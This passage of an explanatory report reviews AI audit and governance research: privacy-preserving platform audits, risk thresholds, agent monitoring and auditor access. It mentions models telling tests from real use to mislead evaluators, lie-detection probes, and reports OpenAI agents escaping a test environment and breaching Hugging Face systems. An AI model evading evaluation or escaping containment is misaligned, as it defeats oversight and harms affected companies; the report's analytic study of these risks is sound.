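A result can still reveal something about one person. Suppose a researcher asks how many people in a dataset work in mining, and the true answer is 1,000. Anyone who already knows everyone else's job, and counts 999 miners among them, can work out that the last person is a miner too. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a measured amount of random noise to the answer. With noise that averages about 10 in either direction, the server might report 1,007. If the last person were not a miner, the true count would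 be 999, and the server would be almost as likely to report 1,007.

A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit on one person's influence, so that no answer is more than e^ε times as likely with the person in the count as without. For a simple count, a standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, with a scale of 1/ε. A scale of 10 means ε is 0.1, and e^0.1 is about 1.11, so one person's presence can make any answer at most about 11% more likely. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 1,000 but makes a count of 12 useless.

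A researcher could average out the noise by asking the same question many times, so each question uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. The company sets the budget and PySyft enforces it, according to *OpenMined*, an entry in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques.

### What the audits found

According to OpenDP, whose software added the noise, LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. The researchers asked whether activity differed between industries and whether the choice of algorithm affected who saw job advertisements. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reported that technology, finance and law were over-represented by a factor of two to three compared with US employment. The paper presents this as evidence that the method can uncover subtle bias in algorithms. The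 evidence is weak, because the comparison would look the same if office workers posted more on LinkedIn and the algorithm treated everyone alike.

The researchers compared three Dailymotion algorithms using 10 million recommendation records that the company provided. Each video had a "suggestiveness" score that combined signs of violence and sexual content. The main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores. The other two recommended only videos that scored below 0.5, perhaps because Dailymotion wanted to protect advertisers or comply with rules. The researchers concluded that Dailymotion's algorithms do not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

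They also used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly each site spread its recommendations. It is 0 when every item gets an equal share and close to 1 when one item gets nearly everything. Dailymotion's main algorithm scored 0.68, with the top 10% of videos receiving 75% of recommendations. LinkedIn's AI ranking scored 0.31 and its traditional ranking 0.28, a gap that could be noise. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* highlights the contrast between the sites, but the two sites' records aren't very comparable because LinkedIn's covered only the first post in each feed.

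Neither audit measured terrorist content or whether recommendations radicalize people, the concerns that prompted the initiative. The pilot mainly tested whether this kind of access works. The four researchers who wrote its technical report were independent of the platforms, but Wagh and colleagues list all four as affiliated with OpenMined, which made the tools. It is therefore less clear how well the tools would serve people with no connection to OpenMined.

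Even this team had trouble with LinkedIn's mock data, which was small and tidy. The real data had many extreme values, so code that worked on the mock data failed on the real data, and the researchers had to learn about the real data through repeated requests. According to the UK government's *OpenMined* entry, both companies used differential privacy to protect their data, but Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion chose to approve each query by hand instead.

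### The company still chooses what to show

A company that uses PySyft decides whether to take part, which records to load and which questions to answer. The UK entry criticizes audits through interfaces that companies design themselves, because a company can then refuse any audit the interface doesn't support. PySyft gives the company much the same power by requiring its approval. A company could also delete records that reflect badly on it before the audit, or present a different model from the one its customers use.

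Incomplete data can mislead auditors even when nobody intends to deceive them. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of decision systems, such as one that recommends whether to grant parole. Totals protected by differential privacy were usually good enough to measure unequal treatment of groups, but not to investigate its causes. Incomplete data tended to make disparities look smaller than they were. Artificial data also hid disparities, so mock data is suitable for testing code but not for drawing conclusions. Zaccour and colleagues favor remote analysis of complete, real records, which PySyft allows if the company loads those records.

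In CSET's own article on the project, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) accept part of the objection, acknowledging that in every deployment so far, companies could refuse any question. They argue that the technology removes privacy and trade secrets as a conclusive excuse for refusing access, and that a law such as the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act could then compel companies to cooperate with important research. Toner's program funded OpenMined, so their favorable view of the tools is not an outside assessment.

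The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to pay for independent audits, but when Srba and colleagues (2026) examined a selection of the reports, they found inconsistent methods and little technical depth on systems that use AI. Tools like PySyft could plausibly add that depth, and laws of this kind could require companies to take part. The pilot tested only the tools, with companies that had volunteered.

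### From social media to AI models

Beers and Toner also describe OpenMined's later exercise with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It went further than the social media audits by hiding each side's material from the other. The institute's test questions were run on the model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that can prove which code it ran. Anthropic could see the test code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights. The test took less than two hours after setup. The model was GPT-2, an old public model, and the biology questions were also public, so the exercise involved no actual secrets. Testing the largest models this way would still require a lot of engineering. OpenMined has since announced a similar test of a proprietary model.

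Governments have shown interest in the Christchurch work, mostly by publicizing it. The UK entry, written in OpenMined's voice, warned that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. OpenMined announced that the project was one of 50 chosen from 770 submissions for display at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The project's listing in the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) expresses a hope of expanding it into a global research network. None of this is evidence that a regulator has relied on the audits' findings.

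Money and attention have meanwhile moved toward AI models. Open Philanthropy recommended $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined to use PySyft and secure enclaves in evaluating frontier models, according to Good Ventures. That is far more than the whole budget announced for the first Christchurch project. A December 2024 grant helped the Christchurch Call become a foundation. The grant was partly for tools to study algorithms and radicalization, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* (2024). In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, the foundation's chief executive, Ash (2026), worries that as resources shift to AI, companies, governments and researchers have fewer places to work together on older online harms.

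## Frameworks for risk thresholds, agent monitoring and auditors' access

Three of the nine grants concern rules that developers and governments could adopt. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, studied when a model's risks become intolerable. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, studied how to catch an AI agent's mistakes while it works. Percy Liang and Daniel Ho at Stanford received a grant to study how much access auditors need. The first two teams credit CSET. No Stanford paper has a confirmed tie to the grant, though Ho has published on nearly the same question.

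### Berkeley's answer to the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish how they manage the risks of their frontier models and to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it. Also in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define such thresholds before the next summit, in France. Neither group specified where the thresholds should be.

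Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) proposed risk thresholds in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They thank FRG for supporting their "ongoing work in this space." Anthony Barrett, one of the three people on CSET's list, was first author of the November 2024 draft but is not an author of the final report.

The report covers eight kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
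- cyberattacks
- models acting without human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxic content, including sexual images of children
- discrimination
- economic and social disruption

The draft covered only abilities that malicious people could misuse. The team held a roundtable in Berkeley on November 12 and an online workshop on December 16, with people from companies, universities, civil society and government. Participants argued that much of the danger would build up gradually, as developers put AI into areas such as lending and health care. A new draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was consistent with this view. Raman and colleagues therefore added slower, society-wide harms, along with three case studies to show that their advice could work in practice.

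The wider scope brings in some thresholds that are hard to test. A model crosses the economic threshold if it can displace a "substantial number" of jobs and leave large groups in poverty, without measures such as a basic income to protect them. A developer can't measure that before release, and much of it depends on what governments do.

### Margins, baselines and severity

Raman and colleagues want thresholds set well below the point of disaster. They distinguish detectable, substantial and severe increases in risk, and would generally set the threshold at "substantial." Because tests can miss a model's capabilities and users can often get around its safeguards, they think some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards. This is consistent with the failures that Henderson's team found in open-weight models.

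They would measure the increase against what people could do without the model, usually using web search instead. Comparing a new model only with existing ones is riskier. If each of five successive releases gave an attacker 5 percentage points more help than the last, no single increase would look large, but the total would be 25 points.

The last step is to compare the likelihood of each harm with its severity. Severity is measured on a scale with bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths. The team points to scales that CSET researchers had already published for classifying harm from AI. A regulator could then set the highest tolerable likelihood for each level of harm.

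### The weapons threshold, from principle to number

The recommended threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is met when a model is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. The case study defines this in terms testers can measure.

It relies on uplift studies, which compare two groups of people given the same attack-planning task. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. Experts then grade the plans for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The model crosses the threshold if, at any stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

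- raises the estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy or completeness of the plan by at least 25 points
- on other scales, closes half the gap between non-experts and experts, if that is a gain of at least 10 points

For example, if plans made with the internet alone averaged 40% for accuracy, the threshold would be 65%, a gain of 25 points. Small studies give imprecise results, so testers must also decide which figure to compare with the threshold. If the average gain were 15 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 28, the average would be below the threshold but the upper end of the interval would be above it. Raman and colleagues would respond to such an overlap with a larger study.

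The numbers are the most usable part of the report, but the case for 25 points is weak. The figure matches a warning level that Anthropic had already used, and the team doesn't derive it from an estimate of how many attacks or deaths it would allow. Looking at one stage at a time can also miss a large overall change. If an attack has four stages that must all work, and each has a 50% chance, it succeeds about 6% of the time. A model that raises each chance to 70% stays below the threshold because it adds only 20 points per stage, but the attack now succeeds 24% of the time, almost four times as often.

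The other two case studies, on deception and misinformation, are less definite. Raman and colleagues thought that methods of catching a model misleading its evaluators were too immature to rely on. They suggested instead treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%), unless there is strong evidence that the model is aligned. They had low confidence in this number, partly because a deceptive model could answer at random when asked to tell the two apart. They set no general threshold for misinformation, because a wrong answer about house plants does less harm than one about a diagnosis.

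### Compute, capability or risk

The weapons threshold is a capability threshold, one of three types that Raman and colleagues compare.

| Type | Hypothetical trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training takes more than 10^25 calculations | A simple first filter for models that need a closer look | Better data and methods can produce the same abilities with less compute |
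| Capability | The model improves attack plans by 25 points | Testers can measure it without estimating how likely an attack is | The level of risk that the developer accepts stays implicit |
| Risk | The yearly chance of 1,000 deaths exceeds a set limit | It states openly how much harm is acceptable | Estimates for rare disasters are very uncertain |

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold, as did a US executive order that the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025. In early 2025 the Berkeley team put the frontier at about 10^25 calculations. A threshold set at that level can quickly become outdated. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 calculations would fall below the threshold but could match one that had needed 1.2 × 10^25.

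Compute thresholds appear in FRG's work mainly in this report, since CSET describes none of the nine grants as a compute project. The Center for AI Safety compared models' honesty with their training compute but proposed no rule. In their 2025 article *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues repeated that compute thresholds have significant limitations.

According to Raman and colleagues, Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 for defining thresholds primarily in terms of risk, meaning likelihood and impact. This approach accounts for how the danger of an ability depends on what else an attacker needs. A novice who learns how a weapon works poses little danger if the materials are impossible to get. Koessler and colleagues also wanted stricter limits when an assessment covers fewer routes to harm. If a developer studies only one of five equally likely routes, its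 limit for that route should be about a fifth of the total risk it would accept.

One objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. The Berkeley report cites a biology study that estimated an accidental laboratory release might cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The top of that range is 23 times the bottom, and critics disputed the study's assumptions. Estimates of AI risk have even less history to draw on.

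Raman and colleagues reply that the difficulty makes it more important for developers to try. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds that combine several kinds of evidence and err on the side of caution. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection, because when they had to choose a number for weapons, they used capability tests for lack of reliable risk estimates.

Several of the same researchers have since worked on the estimates. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks, which break a risk into linked events and give each event a probability that depends on the events before it. In a hypothetical phishing campaign, 10% of the emails get past a company's filters and employees open 10% of those, so 1% succeed. If AI raised those rates to 20% and 30%, 6% would succeed. Analysts can see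 which probabilities changed and update them when new evidence arrives.

The probabilities are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative models and concluded that no standard method exists for turning an AI model's test results into probabilities. Their acknowledgements don't mention FRG, so the paper counts as work by grantees on the same subject.

There is also disagreement over who should set the thresholds. Newman and colleagues argued that companies should not decide alone, noting that Google had set its own cyberattack threshold and judged for itself how close its Gemini model was to crossing it. However, outsiders have no agreed alternative. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in 2024 and wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

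### Watching agents while they work

A threshold helps a developer decide whether to release a model, while the Partnership on AI's project covers the period after release, when agents take actions such as sending messages or moving money. The project's main publication so far is *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025). In its blog post *Agents of Change*, the organization calls this the first publication from its work on a monitoring framework and says that a CSET grant provided seed funding for the work. The term "seed funding" suggests that CSET did not expect to pay for all of it.

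Real-time failure detection is software that follows an agent's actions as they happen, flags anything unusual, and either stops the agent or alerts a person. It can cost about as much as running the agent, so the framework helps developers decide where they need it most. The framework focuses on the upper levels of a five-level scale, where agents carry out several steps on their own and one error can lead to others. Three factors then determine how much monitoring an agent needs.

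| Factor | Calls for more monitoring | Calls for less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handles financial data, affects someone's health, or can alter critical code | Schedules meetings or summarizes text |
| Reversibility | Transfers money, deletes data or sends messages | Works in a test environment |
| Affordances (what the agent's design lets it do) | Chooses its own tools and remembers past sessions | Follows a fixed sequence with set tools |

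Affordances are the closest of the three to autonomy. An agent that picks its own tools can fail in ways its developer did not foresee, so checks on single actions may not be enough. The report recommends layered checks before an action, during it, and across a series of steps. For example, a travel-booking agent could search for flights with little supervision, but software might check the traveler's name and the price before the agent pays.

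The examples don't show how to combine the factors, and there is no score or cutoff, so developers have to use their own judgment. Scheduling counts as low-stakes and sending messages as irreversible, but an agent that schedules meetings and sends invitations does both. Most people would probably accept light monitoring of such an agent, which suggests that stakes should usually matter more than reversibility.

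False alarms are a bigger practical problem. Suppose agents at a large company take a million actions a day, of which 100 are serious failures. A detector that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the normal actions would produce about 10,000 alerts, and only 90 of them would be real. The report warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm its operators. Limiting close monitoring to the riskiest actions reduces alerts, which is a good argument for the framework, though the framework is rough.

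Monitoring AI agents depends on records that many companies lack. A later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, found that the software frameworks used to build agents don't consistently produce these records. In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen wrote in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that no mature monitoring system existed for the number and complexity of agents in use. Madhulika Srikumar is also the first author listed on the 2025 report.

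### What auditors need to see

When the company that runs a system is also the one monitoring it, outsiders still have to take the company's word. How much an outside auditor can check depends on the kind of access they have. An auditor with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers. An auditor with white-box access can also see the model's internal workings, such as its activations, the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next. Gray-box access is in between, and may include the probabilities the model gives to different words.

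Sarah Cen, then at Stanford, addressed this question before Ho's work. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors should get at least black-box access. Black-box access doesn't expose trade secrets, the same test works on different systems, and the results clearly come from the system itself. But it can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

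Cen and Alur work out what else an auditor needs by treating an audit as a statistical test. A regulator first chooses what to presume, for example that a hiring tool treats men and women equally. The auditor must then find enough evidence to reject that presumption. The regulator also chooses what rate of false accusations to accept. At a 5% rate, about 5 of every 100 fair tools will fail. Once the regulator has made these choices, statistics can be used to calculate how much evidence, and therefore how much access, the auditor needs.

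*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also from 2024, argues for giving auditors more than black-box access. Auditors with white-box access can, for example, retrain a model, and documents about its development help them design better tests. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur present black-box access as a minimum and accept that some audits need more.

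*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, published November 25, 2026) measured experimentally how much extra access helps, which neither of the two papers above did. Ho is one of the two Stanford grantees, but FRG's role in the paper is unconfirmed. Liang is not an author.

Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to judge other models. They varied how far into the model a probe could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. Probe size represented the auditor's computing power, which is unrelated to training compute thresholds. For each combination, they kept the best probe's result, then looked for combinations that worked equally well. Where more queries could make up for less access, a company that refused to open its model could offer the auditor more queries instead.

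The answer depended on the task:

- **Measuring fairness.** Probes estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access.
- **Catching manipulation.** Probes had to notice when a developer passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Access was decisive, and early hidden layers helped most.
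- **Detecting lies.** On four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, the first hidden layer that a probe could see made the main difference. Further layers added little, while more data and larger probes helped modestly. On kinds of lies absent from the training data, more access did not always help, but larger probes did.

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages, and small samples estimate averages poorly. Seeing inside the model is a poor substitute for querying it about more people. For example, if a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the true gap is 15 points, but an auditor who simply counts approvals among 50 people from each group will typically be off by about 10 points.

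Regulators can't yet use these results to decide how much access to require for a frontier model. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, and the largest probe had only 200,000 parameters. Unlike a real auditor, the researchers also knew the right answers in advance. Better audit methods might achieve more with the same resources, so Goyal and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

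Access clearly mattered in one case they describe, in which OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Remote tools like OpenMined's could make wider access safer, but a company would still have to agree to it.

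### Citations and influence

The clearest citations of the Berkeley report are in the team's own later work. Jackson and colleagues build on it directly, and Newman and colleagues summarize it for a general audience. No company safety framework, version of the EU code or US bill is known to cite it. Jackson and colleagues surveyed company policies and found that most still define cyber thresholds by capability. Meta starts from harmful outcomes instead, which is closer to what the Berkeley report recommends, but the survey doesn't connect Meta's choice to the report.

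The EU code is a similar case. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) noted that a draft called for tiers of risk, an idea close to Berkeley's. But Raman and colleagues say they were influenced by the draft they discuss, which came out in December 2024, before their final report. Their report also drew on Biden administration policies, including the executive order on AI that Trump rescinded the month before publication.

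The Partnership on AI's report could reach companies and CSET more directly, because its authors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft, GitHub and CSET. Their participation may have spread its ideas, but it doesn't show that any of these organizations adopted the framework. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems and that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls for closer monitoring. Both documents support the framework's general aim, but neither is known to cite it.

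Goyal and colleagues' paper is too recent to have had much effect. They hope it will inform audit rules, and they mention proposed federal legislation that would require audits of frontier AI companies. They note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, which defines reportable incidents narrowly.
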